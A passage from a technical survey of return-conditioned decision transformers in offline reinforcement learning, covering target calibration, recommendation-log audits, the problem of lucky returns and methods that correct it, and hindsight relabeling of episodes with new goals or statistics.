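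RADT's error on that data set rose from 1.8 to 50.15, a larger error than ignoring the target would give. A robot whose gait broke down at unfamiliar targets would produce an error like that. Some of Q-ALIGN DT's advantage may come from reaching higher returns than the other models can, as well as from following achievable targets more closely.

The critic helps less when rewards are rare. On Hopper's medium data, the rank correlation between its predictions and the achieved returns was 0.94. In two mazes that reward the robot only for reaching the goal, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.26, so the ordering penalty relied on much less accurate rankings.

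### Asking for a speed

The most striking result in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* looks at first like a change of goal. HalfCheetah's original reward is forward speed minus a cost for effort, so faster is generally better. The researchers then gave the trained model a different task, running at a requested speed between 0 and 3. The new reward subtracts the gap between actual and requested speed:

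$$-\,|v_t - v_{\text{target}}|$$

It also includes a cost for effort. Running faster than requested now loses reward, although it would have earned more under the old rule.

The researchers translated each speed into a return target without retraining the model. The original episodes lasted 1,000 steps, so their first guess at the target for a speed $v$ was $1000 \times v$. For the slowest and fastest speeds, they tried 40 targets around that guess and kept the best. They then interpolated linearly between those two targets to set the targets for all other speeds.

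| Method | Trained on the speed task? | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-DT with expert prompts | yes | −38.6 |
| Q-ALIGN DT | no | −142.3 |
| Prompt-DT without prompts | yes | −188.4 |
| Original decision transformer | no | −764.6 |

Prompt-DT is a decision transformer that receives a short sample of expert behaviour, here five steps, to identify the task. The new episodes last 200 steps, so a return of −142.3 means the robot missed the requested speed by at most about 0.7 per step on average. The original decision transformer was calibrated the same way and lost about 3.8 in reward per step. Its returns did not follow the targets smoothly enough for linear interpolation between two settings to work.

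This is good evidence that Q-ALIGN DT controls the amount of the old reward, which combines speed and effort. It does not show that a user can set a new goal, because the target is still an amount of the old reward. While the robot runs, the program subtracts only the old reward from the target. The new speed-matching reward is used only in the calibration trials and the final scoring. A desired speed can be translated into a target because speed and the old return rise together, so each speed corresponds to an amount of old reward.

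The user of the parcel-trained delivery robot relied on a similar coincidence when typing 2 to get a careful trip. Someone who wanted HalfCheetah to land softly could not do the same if soft and hard landings involved the same speed and effort, because both would earn the same return.

The advantage was smaller at higher speeds. For requested speeds from 4 to 10, in episodes of 1,000 steps, Q-ALIGN DT averaged −1,637.5 and the original decision transformer averaged −2,543.4. At a requested speed of 6, the original did slightly better.

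### Rewriting the returns in film-rating histories

In a simulator, researchers can run the model and add up the rewards. A company with only a log of past customers cannot do that, so it may change the target and see how the predictions change. In *Auditing Return Conditioning as a Control Knob*, Wang (2026) tested what this kind of check can establish.

The August 2026 audit used a decision transformer trained on MovieLens, a large public collection of film ratings. The model takes a user's last 20 interactions as input and predicts the genre of the next film. Its return label is the sum of the next 20 ratings, each scaled so that the highest possible rating is 1. Wang raised the target from 9.7 to 17.7, a range that covers most of the labels in the data.

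When Wang wrote the target into all 20 return positions in the window, the share of crime films among the predictions rose by 23.61 percentage points. When only the current position changed, it rose by 1.77 points. Changing the last five positions moved it by 12.26 points. Rewriting all 20 creates a history that no user had, in which the return from future ratings is the same at every step.

Wang also trained a model on returns shuffled among the time steps of each user's history. Rewriting all of this model's returns moved the crime share by only 2.08 points, so most of the original response depended on each return being at the right step. The real labels therefore affected the predictions, but that does not mean a higher target would have led people to films they liked more.

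To look for such an effect, Wang compared ratings in the cases where the model's top prediction matched the genre the user actually watched next. When the current return was changed from low to high, the average matched rating rose by about 0.004 stars. This is a weak test because it cannot measure how users would have rated films they never watched. Wang also ran it only for the one-position change, so it does not show how the full rewrite would affect ratings.

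The same procedure produced no steering on a collection of anime ratings. Rewriting all 20 returns changed the share of dramas by −0.03 points, and no genre's share changed by more than about 0.3 points. One possible reason is that the anime return labels gave the network little information that the state didn't already contain. The user's history predicted about three quarters of the variation in those labels, compared with a third to a half for films.

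The film result is limited because Wang picked the crime genre after exploring the data, and because the model predicts genres instead of choosing films to show people. Neither kind of rewriting quite reproduces the runtime loop of an ordinary decision transformer. After 20 steps of that loop, every return in the window is the user's target minus the rewards received up to that point. The audit is therefore strong evidence against treating a change in predictions as proof of control, but much weaker evidence of how well a decision transformer tracks its target when it can act.

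### Whether the older returns are needed

*Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, January 2026) argues that a model should need only the latest return-to-go. A window of returns-to-go is equivalent to the latest one, which sets the target for future reward, plus a list of past rewards. In the standard theory of decisions with incomplete information, the past observations and actions already contain everything relevant about the present state, so the past rewards add nothing.

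Decoupled DT sends only observations and actions through the transformer, which shortens the input by a third. The latest return-to-go then rescales and shifts the transformer's output just before the network predicts an action, much as in one of RADT's two parts. The score rose from 68.3 to 99.4 on Hopper's medium data, but only from 42.5 to 43.0 on HalfCheetah's.

Simply blocking the older returns in an ordinary decision transformer raised the Hopper score only to 69.1. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from how the return enters the network rather than from removing older returns. Wang and colleagues report scores but not tracking errors, so their results don't show whether the model follows mid-range targets any better. They expect older returns to help when past rewards contain information that the observations do not.

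### Letting the program choose the target

Many users want the highest return they can get but do not know what number to ask for. As early as 2019, Kumar and colleagues drew targets from a normal distribution and updated it during training with a soft maximum of the returns seen so far.

The problem is harder when one model plays many games with different scoring. Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, trained a single model on 41 Atari games. It predicts a probability for each possible return before it predicts an action. The program then favours higher returns by sampling according to

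$$\log P(R \mid \text{history}) + \kappa\,\frac{R - R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}}$$

with $\kappa = 10$. Returns run from −20 to 100, so a return 12 points higher gets about 2.7 times the weight. As in the route-finding puzzle of the 2021 paper, the model's own prediction holds this preference back, and the program repeats the choice at every step. The model averaged 126% of human-level performance, from data that averaged 101%.

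Under the formula, expert play becomes steadily more likely as the return rises towards a ceiling that is the same in every game. Tatematsu and Wachi (2025) found that this fits some games badly in *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer*. In TimePilot, the best recorded return is far below the common ceiling. In Amidar, expert episodes cluster around a middle value. For each game, their method calculates the fraction of recorded episodes at each return that came from expert play. It also relies less on the model's predicted returns when these differ from the recorded ones. The method improved play in many games without retraining.

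Other methods set the target from the current state. *Bayesian Reparameterization of Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Energy-based Models* (2023) looks for the highest return that the model has at least a chosen probability of reaching, which keeps the target close to the training data. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) describes Autotuned Decision Transformer, which takes its targets from learned value functions, and Reinformer, which trains a network to predict an optimistic return-to-go.

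When the target is set automatically, the user doesn't have to guess a number and is less likely to request a return far outside the training data, but can no longer choose a low or middling return. A model that always receives the highest plausible target behaves much more like an ordinary trained policy.

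## Returns that happened and returns that can be expected

A return label records what one episode earned, including any effect of luck. A user who sets a target usually wants actions that earn about that much on average. An episode's return equals this average if the same actions always lead to the same result. *You Can't Count on Luck* points out that the simulated robots and Atari games behind most published results are close to that case. Good control on those tasks is therefore weak evidence of good control in driving, conversation and other tasks where chance matters.

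### A sure 5 or a small chance of 10

Suppose a log contains only one-step episodes. A safe action always pays 5. A gamble pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise pays 0. The recorded agent chose each action half the time. An ideal return-conditioned model then behaves like this:

| Target | Episodes with that label | Model's choice | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | winning gambles | always gamble | 1 |
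| 5 | safe actions | always safe | 5 |
| 0 | losing gambles | always gamble | 1 |

Every episode labelled 10 is a winning gamble and every episode labelled 0 is a losing one, so the model gambles whether the target is 10 or 0. It can copy the choice to gamble but not the win. A larger log would not help, because the same share of gambles would win.

If an engineer labelled each episode with the average return of its action, the safe episodes would get 5 and all the gambles would get 1. A target of 5 would still select the safe action. A target of 10 would match no episode, because no action earns 10 on average.

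In this log the user can avoid the problem by setting a target of 5, but a modest target is not always safe. *You Can't Count on Luck* gives an example with three equally common actions. One always returns 1, and another returns 1 half the time but averages −2.5. A third of the episodes that earned 1 came from this second action, so a model given a target of 1 chooses it a third of the time and averages −0.17, when it could earn 1 every time by always choosing the first.

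### Conditions for near-optimal play

The guarantee that Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved limits how far a model falls short of the best possible policy, as well as how far it falls short of its target. With a suitable target, the loss compared with the best policy is at most

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_f) \le \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 3\right)H^2$$

Here $J$ is a policy's average return, $\pi^*$ is the best policy, and $\pi_f$ is the model's policy when given its target. As before, $\alpha$ is the share of recorded episodes that earned the target, $\epsilon$ is how often chance changes the outcome of an action, and $H$ is the number of steps. Each reward lies between 0 and 1. If nothing but the starting state is random, and the log covers a target equal to the best return achievable from that state, the model plays optimally.

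$\epsilon$ has to be small compared with $\alpha$, not just small in itself. In the gamble, $\epsilon$ is 0.1. Winning gambles make up a twentieth of the log, so $\alpha$ is 0.05 for a target of 10. If the gamble won only one time in a thousand, both numbers would shrink, but their ratio would still be 2. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a version where the safe action yields $1-\epsilon$ and the gamble yields 1 with probability $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon$ at 0.01, a model with a target of 1 chooses the gamble, which yields 0.01 on average, over a certain 0.99.

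In another of their examples, no target makes the model reliably choose the better option. One option pays 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, but the recorded agent chose the better one only a tenth of the time. The two options are therefore equally common among episodes that earned 1, since 0.1 × 0.9 equals 0.9 × 0.1. Given a target of 1, the model picks each option half the time and averages 0.5, while always choosing the better option would average 0.9. The only other label is 0, and given that target the model almost always picks the worse option.

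Coverage can be poor even when chance plays no part. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a task where the better first action leads to a state that can give a reward of 1 per step, but the recorded agent collects it only a tenth of the time. The worse first action leads to a state with a reward of 0.5 per step, which the agent collects half the time. A total of 1 is then 2.5 times as likely after the worse action, and a total of 2 is about six times as likely. Only totals above $H/2$ are more likely after the better action, and at most one episode in $10^{H/2}$ reaches such a total, which is one in ten billion for a 20-step task.

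The choice of reward function affects coverage too. In a simulated navigation task with data from a random walk, return-conditioned models did well when the reward rose steadily towards the goal. When a ring of −1 rewards surrounded the goal, few walks had positive returns, and the models never learned to achieve a positive return.

Dynamic programming methods avoid both problems in theory. They estimate an action's value as its reward plus the estimated value of the next state, so they can average over chance and combine steps from different episodes. They need good coverage of individual steps but not of whole high-return episodes. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also found that these methods are often unstable in practice, which is one reason to repair the labels instead of giving up return conditioning.

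### Averaging over luck

*You Can't Count on Luck* gives a test for whether a model can reliably achieve what a label stands for. With unlimited data, and for any label $z$ that occurs in the log, it can do so exactly when

$$P(s_t \mid \text{history}) = P(s_t \mid \text{history},\ \text{label} = z)$$

Someone who knows the history, including the latest action, should learn nothing more from the label about what the environment will do next. A realised return fails this test in the gamble, because a label of 10 shows that the gamble won. Labelling by the chosen action passes, and so does labelling by that action's average return.

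The paper's method, ESPER, learns labels of this kind in three steps:

1. A clustering network sorts whole episodes into groups. A second network tries to predict each next state from the history and the group, and the clustering network learns to make those predictions worse. This pushes information about luck out of the groups. The groups must also help to predict the recorded actions, which prevents the network from putting every episode in one group.
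2. Another network learns the average return of each group.
3. A decision transformer trains with these averages as its labels.

Ideally, the method would put the safe episodes in one group and all the gambles in another, with labels 5 and 1. The paper compared ESPER with an ordinary decision transformer and with conservative Q-learning (CQL), a dynamic programming method that keeps its value estimates deliberately low. These are the best average returns each achieved, where 1 is the maximum:

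| Task | Decision transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-action gamble | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four, erratic opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Simplified 2048 (a sliding-tile puzzle) | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper's text gives the decision transformer's best result in Connect Four as 0.2 instead of 0.8, but ESPER does better than either figure. ESPER also made the target more useful as a control. In 2048, changing the target moved the win rate between about 30% and 80%. Training the ordinary model on all five million frames of the 2048 data, instead of 5% of them, did not improve it, as one would expect if its labels were at fault.

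### Removing chance from the label

*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) aims to close gaps in ESPER. ESPER's second network predicts states but not rewards, so the groups can still depend on luck that affects only the reward. Two very different behaviours with the same average return also get the same label, and the model may blend them.

Yang and colleagues also found a problem for models that see only the current state. Suppose an agent makes two choices, each 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally common. One label covers 0–0 and 1–1, and another covers 0–1 and 1–0. Only the agent's choices are random. Under the first label, each choice is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so a model with no memory of the first choice produces a combination from the wrong group half the time. The theorem in *You Can't Count on Luck* avoids this problem because its policy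 sees the whole history.

Dichotomy of Control replaces the return with a learned code $z$, a short list of numbers that a network computes from the rest of the episode. The policy learns to predict actions from the history and this code. Training penalises any information the code carries about chance, with the aim that

$$\mathrm{MI}(r_t; z \mid h_t, a_t) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{MI}(s_{t+1}; z \mid h_t, a_t) = 0$$

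MI is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity doesn't help predict the other, and $h_t$ is the history up to and including the current state. The code may therefore describe what the agent will do, but not how the environment will respond.

Using the code requires two more networks. One proposes codes that are plausible for the starting state, and the other predicts the average return for each code. At runtime the program samples several codes, picks the one with the highest predicted return and keeps it for the whole episode. The user no longer enters a target return, although the same predictions could be used to find a code for a middling return.

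If the two constraints hold exactly, the predicted return equals the policy's true average return. The proof compares the recorded episodes that share a code with new episodes run under that code. The actions have the same probabilities in both because the policy copied them, and the rewards and next states do too because the code carries no information about them. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and perfect training. In practice, the penalty only pushes the mutual information towards zero.

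Yang and colleagues tested their method, Dichotomy of Control, on 1,000 recorded choices from the two-option problem for which no target works. It matched the best possible average at every setting, while the return-conditioned model favored neither option. They also tested it on FrozenLake, a grid game where the agent sometimes slips sideways. When 30% of the recorded agent's moves were random, the decision transformer did about as well as Dichotomy of Control. At 70%, the decision transformer was hardly better than plain imitation, while Dichotomy of Control learned reasonable policies.

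### Labels that assume better play later

A realised return can misrepresent an action because of later mistakes as well as luck. If the recorded agent made a good first move and then played badly, the first move gets a low label. Averaging over similar episodes would not correct this if the agent usually played badly afterwards. *Q-learning Decision Transformer* (Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez, 2023) changes the label to an estimate of what good play could still have earned.

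They first train a value function with CQL. A program then works backwards through each episode and computes new labels:

$$R_{t-1} = r_{t-1} + \max\left(R_t,\ \hat{V}(s_t)\right)$$

$\hat{V}(s_t)$ is the estimated value of the state. Suppose an agent earns 1 on its first step and nothing afterwards, so its original label is 1. If the estimated value of the second state is 4, based on other episodes that passed through it, the new label is 1 + 4 = 5. An ordinary decision transformer then trains on the new labels. The rule takes the larger of the estimated value and the realised return because CQL is designed to underestimate values, so an estimate above the realised return suggests that the agent could have earned more from that state.

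The method can therefore combine the good parts of different episodes, which researchers call stitching. On a six-by-six grid with 100 random episodes, the decision transformer earned 15.9, CQL 40.0 and the relabelled model 42.2. Results on harder tasks were mixed. These are scores on a scale where 100 is expert performance:

| Task | Decision transformer | Relabelled | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze, reward only at the goal | 31.0 | 57.3 | 94.7 |
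| Large maze, reward only at the goal | 2.3 | 31.0 | 49.6 |
| Hopper, medium data, reward only at the end | 57.3 | 50.7 | 23.3 |
| Walker, medium-replay data, reward only at the end | 51.6 | 29.6 | 3.2 |

The new rule can raise a label but never lower one, so it does not correct for lucky wins. The one-step gamble has no later state for the value function to evaluate, so the winning gambles keep the label 10.

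### Errors in learned labels

A realised return accurately records what happened under the reward function, whereas a learned label includes the errors of the network that produced it. In Walker, for example, Yamagata and colleagues found that CQL had overestimated the value of most states, so the labels were higher than the returns the actions could produce. Making CQL much more conservative raised the score from 29.6 to 46.9, still below the 51.6 achieved with the original labels.

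Estimates that are too low cause a different error. CQL multiplied future rewards by 0.99 per step, so a reward 100 steps away counted for 37% of its value. In a maze, this made the estimates too low to replace many labels. When Yamagata and colleagues discounted the labels the same way, the score on the medium maze rose from 13.3 to 48.5.

*You Can't Count on Luck* compared ESPER training runs with different settings in the three-action gamble, and agents did worse when their groups still helped to predict the next state. According to the paper, the competition between ESPER's networks is sensitive to such settings, and the method may fail where the environment is hard to predict.

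With a learned label, subtracting rewards at runtime can also produce targets that don't match the training labels. Suppose an agent takes the gamble in round one and the safe action in round two. The average-return label is 6 at the start and 5 after the first round. If the program subtracts the reward it receives, a win changes the target from 6 to −4 and a loss leaves it at 6, but the label used in training at that point was 5.

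Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, warn of such mismatches in both ESPER and Q-learning Decision Transformer. They keep the realised labels and train a critic to predict the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the return after each action. They then add a penalty based on $(R-\mu)/\sigma$, the distance in standard deviations between the label and the mean return of the model's chosen action. Dividing by $\sigma$ could bring the luck problem back. For a label of 10, the gamble has a distance of (10 − 1)/3 = 3. If the critic gave the safe action a standard deviation of 0.5, its distance would be (10 − 5)/0.5 = 10, so the gamble would receive the smaller penalty.

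### Chance in work from 2025 and 2026

Randomness does not always do this much damage. In Rawat's shop simulation, demand was random, yet the decision transformer came closer to the best achievable return than CQL, which earned 92.6% of it. The target of about 184 was close to the best policy's average return, so it did not single out very lucky episodes. When the recorded prices were almost random instead of good, CQL stayed near 92% and overtook the decision transformer.

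*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (2025) studies models that train repeatedly on their own episodes. It proves that the probability of choosing optimal actions approaches 1 as the environment approaches determinism. The result applies only to situations and commands that also arise in the deterministic version, so it does not cover a user's request for a lucky win.

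Setting the target automatically can make the problem worse. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* sets the target at each state to the highest return-to-go recorded from that state. This allows stitching, because the program can switch to a better episode halfway through. But in the gamble the highest recorded return is 10, so under this rule the program always takes the gamble.

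The paper estimates these high returns partly by expectile regression, a kind of averaging that gives extra weight to results above the estimate. *Endpoint Replay* (2026) points out that value estimates of this kind can chase randomness, and proves that its own expectile method reaches the optimal policy when the environment is deterministic. The gamble shows how much the weight matters. For a weight $\tau$ on results above the estimate $e$ and $1-\tau$ on those below, $e$ solves

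$$\tau \times 0.1 \times (10 - e) = (1-\tau) \times 0.9 \times e$$

With $\tau = 0.5$, the expectile is the ordinary average, 1. With $\tau = 0.9$, it is 5, the same as the safe action's return. With $\tau = 0.99$, it is about 9.2, so the gamble looks far better than the safe action.

In games, a high return may be due to a weak opponent. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) discusses an earlier model that was trained with worst-case returns as labels to address this problem. A move's worst-case return is the return it would get against the most damaging replies. These labels are accurate only if the game itself has no randomness.

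Russo traces the luck problem to a mismatch between what counts as success and what the user wants to maximise. In the gamble, "earned 10" is a poor criterion for success if the user cares about the average. Suppose instead that a program marks each episode as a success with probability equal to its return divided by 10. Half of the safe episodes and a tenth of the gambles then count as successes. A model conditioned on success plays safe five times in six and averages 4.3, compared with 3 for the recorded agent.

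The remaining gambles reflect the caution that Russo found in success conditioning, and repeating the procedure can remove them. If we collect new episodes with the new model and train again, the odds in favour of the safe action rise from 5:1 to 25:1, and after another round to 125:1. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that in a broad class of random environments this process converges to the best policy that uses only actions the first policy sometimes took.

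## Relabeling past episodes with other rewards or statistics

Averaged and value-based return labels correct for luck and later mistakes, but they still measure the original reward. An engineer can give users other goals to choose from by relabeling the same episodes with a different reward or statistic.

Hindsight relabeling gives a past episode a new label for what it achieved under another reward, goal or statistic. This works because every episode is a correct example of how to reach its own outcome. If a robot sets out for the kitchen and ends up in the hall, the episode still shows one way to reach the hall. The same recording can therefore be used to train a model on many goals. Relabeling needs no new episodes, but the model has to train on the new labels before a user can ask for them.

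### Labeling an episode with the state it reached

In *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues describe a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm learns little from this except that the shot failed. But the same movements would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

Their method trains a network that takes a goal as an input alongside the state. After each episode:

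1. The program stores every step with the original goal and the reward it earned.
2. It picks another goal that the episode did reach, such as its final state.
3. It recomputes the reward at every step as if this had been the goal from the start, and stores a second copy.
4. The network trains on both copies.

The second copy is valid because the goal influences the robot's choices but not the physics. The learning algorithm has to be off-policy, meaning it can learn about one goal from actions taken in pursuit of another. The method also needs a function that takes any state and returns a goal that the state satisfies. If the goals are positions for a box, the function returns the box's position in that state.

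Andrychowicz and colleagues first tried relabeling on a puzzle with a string of bits. Each action flips one bit, and the reward is −1 at every step until the string matches a target. With more than about 40 bits, an ordinary learner will practically never see any reward other than −1. A standard algorithm solved the puzzle for up to 13 bits without relabeling and up to 50 with it.

They then simulated a robot arm that had to push a box, slide a puck or lift a box to a given position. The standard algorithm solved none of the three tasks, but with relabeling it solved all of them almost perfectly. Relabeling also helped when the researchers cared about only one goal. It worked best with four or eight new goals for each step, chosen from states that the arm reached later in the same episode. *GCHR* (2025) still draws its goals from these later states.

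Rewarding the arm for moving the object closer to its target solved none of the tasks in any of the versions tested. In some runs the arm learned not to touch the box at all, because pushing it the wrong way reduced its reward.

The user of such a system enters a destination instead of an amount of reward. The RvS networks of Emmons and colleagues can also take a destination, but they imitate the recorded actions. Hindsight experience replay estimates the value of each action for each goal, so it can improve on the recorded route, but like RvS it does not remove luck from the label.

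### Relabeling as inverse reinforcement learning

A program can read a final position from the log, but a task such as "run fast without using much energy" does not correspond to any one state. In *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020) instead look for the task that would make a given episode a good one. This is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would suit the observed behaviour.

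Let $\psi$ be a task, $r_\psi$ its reward function and $\tau$ an episode. Eysenbach and colleagues use a standard model in which an agent pursuing a task produces high-reward episodes exponentially more often:

$$p(\tau \mid \psi) = \frac{1}{Z(\psi)}\,P_{\text{env}}(\tau)\,\exp\left(\sum_t r_\psi(s_t,a_t)\right)$$

$P_{\text{env}}(\tau)$ is the probability of the starting state and of the environment's responses to the actions. $Z(\psi)$ adds up the rest of the expression over all possible episodes, so that dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to 1. Bayes' rule then multiplies by $p(\psi)$, which is how common the task is. Since $P_{\text{env}}$ is the same for every task, it drops out and leaves the relabeling rule:

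$$q(\psi \mid \tau) \propto p(\psi)\,\exp\left(\sum_t r_\psi(s_t,a_t) - \log Z(\psi)\right)$$

The program draws the episode's new label at random from these probabilities.

$Z$ is large for a task on which many episodes earn a lot, either because the task is easy or because its rewards are large numbers. Eysenbach and colleagues illustrate why it matters with two episodes and two tasks, one of which pays much more than the other. The figures below are invented for the same situation, with both tasks equally common:

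| Episode | Reward on task 1 | Reward on task 2 | Chance of label 1, ignoring $Z$ | Chance of label 1, using $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 99.99% | 88% |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 99.3% | 12% |

Episode 2 is the better example of task 2, but without $Z$ it would almost certainly get label 1, because even a mediocre attempt at task 1 earns more than a good attempt at task 2. In practice, the program estimates $Z$ by averaging the exponential of the total reward over a batch of experience. With these two episodes as the batch, $\log Z$ is about 9.4 for task 1 and 2.4 for task 2. Subtracting $\log Z$ from the total reward gives each episode a positive score on the task it is better at and a negative score on the other.

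If a designer added 100 to every episode's reward on task 1, $\log Z$ would also rise by 100 and the labels would stay the same. Eysenbach and colleagues tested this with a simulated running robot by adding a constant to the reward for one task. The constant made no difference when they included $Z$, but when they left it out, too many episodes got that task's label and the trained model performed poorly.

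Labeling an episode with its final state is a special case of the rule. Suppose a task's reward is 0 if the episode ends at the goal and minus infinity if it ends anywhere else. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the rule gives zero probability to every goal except the final state. A route that wastes energy or knocks over a lamp gets the same label as a clean route to the same place. Eysenbach and colleagues remark that this reward is rarely the measure of success that people care about.

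With a less extreme reward, an episode can get a label for a place it never reached. In one small grid, a recorded route from A to B crossed another from C to D, so both B and D counted as plausible goals from A under the rule. A learner trained on these labels could reach every goal, while one trained with final states as labels could reach only some.

On six goal-reaching tasks, agents trained with the rule learned at least as fast as those trained with the other relabeling methods. The rule also worked on tasks that final-state labels cannot describe, such as one where a walking robot's reward combined its height, speed, foot position and effort.

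Eysenbach and colleagues also built an imitation version, which is the closest to a decision transformer. They discarded the task labels of a mixed set of demonstrations, used the rule to infer new ones, and trained a network to predict each action from the state and the inferred task. This network earned far more reward than plain imitation of the mixture, which did no better than random.

Those demonstrations were competent to begin with. An episode's task probabilities always add up to 1, so an episode that is bad at every task still gets a task label. The imitation version treats it as a demonstration, whereas a return label would at least record that the episode went badly.

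### Choosing the task on which an episode ranks highest

*Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Pinto and Abbeel, 2020) avoids the problem of scale by using ranks. The method draws candidate tasks at random and computes what the new episode and the stored recent episodes would have earned on each. It then labels the new episode with the task where that episode beats the largest share of the stored ones. In the table above, this gives label 1 to episode 1 and label 2 to episode 2. Multiplying a task's rewards by ten would not change the ranks, so the method needs no $Z$.

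Scoring every stored episode on every candidate task takes a lot of computation. A version that needs less computation takes the episode's return on each task, subtracts the return the current policy is expected to earn on that task, and picks the task with the largest difference.

To check the labels, Li and colleagues ran a fully trained policy on 1,000 known tasks that differed in their penalty for energy use, among other things. They then tested whether each method could identify the task from the episode. Ranking came fairly close to the true energy penalty. The version that used less computation was slightly more precise but failed when the penalty was large, and choosing the task with the highest raw reward did poorly throughout.

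Another of their tasks rewards a point for reaching a goal and penalises it for passing near an obstacle. When the point took a curved path, the ranking method put the new goal at the end of the path and the obstacle inside the curve, where it would justify the detour. Hindsight experience replay could move the goal but had no way to choose a new position for the obstacle. The ranking method reached higher final performance on this task and a similar one with a robot arm.

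### Labels made from any statistic

The 2020 methods choose a label from a family of reward functions. The Generalized Decision Transformer can use any statistic of an episode. Furuta and colleagues call the general problem hindsight information matching, and write it as

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[D\left(I^{\Phi}(\tau),\, z\right)\right]$$

Here $z$ is the label the user asks for, $\tau$ is an episode the policy $\pi$ produces in response, $I^{\Phi}(\tau)$ is that episode's actual label, and $D$ measures the difference between the two labels. If the label is a return, $D$ is much the same as target-tracking error. $D$ is zero when a recorded episode is paired with its own label, so a model can learn by imitation.

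The designer's choice of a feature function $\Phi$ and an aggregator (the rule for combining the features) defines $I^{\Phi}$:

| Feature at each step | Aggregator | What the user supplies | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| position | keep the last one | a destination | goal-conditioned models |
| reward | sum | a return | decision transformer |
| reward or speed | histogram | a share of steps for each range of values | Categorical Decision Transformer |
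| the whole state | a second transformer | an example episode | Bi-directional Decision Transformer |

The Categorical version divides the feature's range into 31 bins. Its label at each step is the share of the remaining steps that fall into each bin. A program computes these labels backwards from the end of the episode, adding each step to the histogram of the steps after it.

The Bi-directional version doesn't require anyone to choose a feature such as speed or reward. Its second transformer reads the coming states in reverse order and compresses them into a short list of numbers, 16 in the main experiments. Because the network learns what those numbers stand for during training, a user wouldn't know what values to enter, so the system computes them from a recording of the desired behaviour.

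### Tests on running and backflipping

Furuta and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far the robot's behaviour was from the distribution they asked for. This distance is the average amount by which the values in one distribution would have to move to match the other. If a robot always runs at 1.0 when the target is always 1.5, the distance is 0.5.

For one test, they trained separate agents to run at 31 speeds from 0 to 3 and recorded 250 episodes of each. They left three speeds, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, out of the training data and then asked for them. In another, they mixed recordings of a robot running forward with recordings of one doing backflips, and used its vertical speed as the feature. Some targets were pure running or pure backflipping, and others were spliced from 500 steps of running followed by 500 of backflips. These are the average distances:

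| Model | Unseen running speeds | Running and backflips |
|---|---|---|
| Categorical Decision Transformer | 0.140 | 1.594 |
| Plain decision transformer | 0.864 | 2.690 |
| Meta-BC | 0.156 | 1.587 |

The plain model's label was the sum of the feature instead of its histogram, which probably explains its trouble with backflips. A robot's vertical velocities sum to its net change in height, which is close to zero whether it has been running or somersaulting. The histogram counts fast upward and downward movements separately, so they do not cancel.

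The sum is less likely to explain the result on running speeds, because if a robot runs steadily for 200 steps, its speed can be worked out from the total. A robot that always ran at 1.5, whatever the request, would have averaged a distance of about 0.67, which is better than the plain model's result. The original decision transformer also followed speed requests poorly in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, so part of the gap may come from the network's weak response to a single number.

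Meta-BC is an imitation method that identifies the desired behaviour from a sample of experience. It scored about the same as the Categorical version on both tests, which suggests that an informative label matters more than the histogram.

The histogram also helped much less on standard recordings of three robots, where the average distance from the requested distribution of forward speeds was 0.347 for the Categorical version and 0.387 for the plain one. Most of those recordings came from agents pursuing the same reward, so they contained fewer kinds of behaviour for a finer label to separate.

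### What finer labels cost

A finer label divides the same logged episodes among more groups. If 1,000 episodes fall evenly into ten bands of return, each band has 100 examples. Labeling the episodes by four features, with ten bands for each, gives 10,000 combinations, so most combinations have no example.

The Categorical version uses a separate histogram for each feature to limit the number of bins. But separate histograms of speed and height do not show whether the robot was fast while it was low or while it was high. A user would need to add a feature to capture that combination.

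Finer labels also make targets harder for the user to specify. A histogram target has 31 numbers instead of one, and they can easily describe something no robot could do. When Furuta and colleagues made up distributions of forward speed without checking that they were physically possible, the Categorical version's average distance rose from 0.347 to 1.172, which was still better than the plain model's 1.938. They also shifted real histograms up or down by a few bins, and the model could match those that stayed within the range of the data.

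A user who only wants a certain total reward may be better off with the plain return. When the researchers took their targets from unseen recordings, the plain decision transformer's total reward was closer to the recorded total in five of six cases.

### Naming what a failed run achieved

If users give a robot instructions in words, the log may contain no feature that corresponds to them. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a vision-language model to describe what the robot did in a video of each failed attempt. In their example, a robot told to put a green container in a bowl puts a roll of tape there instead, and the attempt becomes a successful example of "put the tape in the bowl".

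The robot learns by comparing several attempts at the same instruction, using an algorithm called GRPO. If all of them fail, they all earn zero and there is nothing to compare. Relabeling then proceeds in two steps:

1. The vision-language model receives the video of one failed attempt and a list of the objects in the scene. It writes a new instruction, or answers "Nothing" if the robot did not touch anything.
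2. It judges every attempt in the group against the new instruction, giving 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 if it cannot tell.

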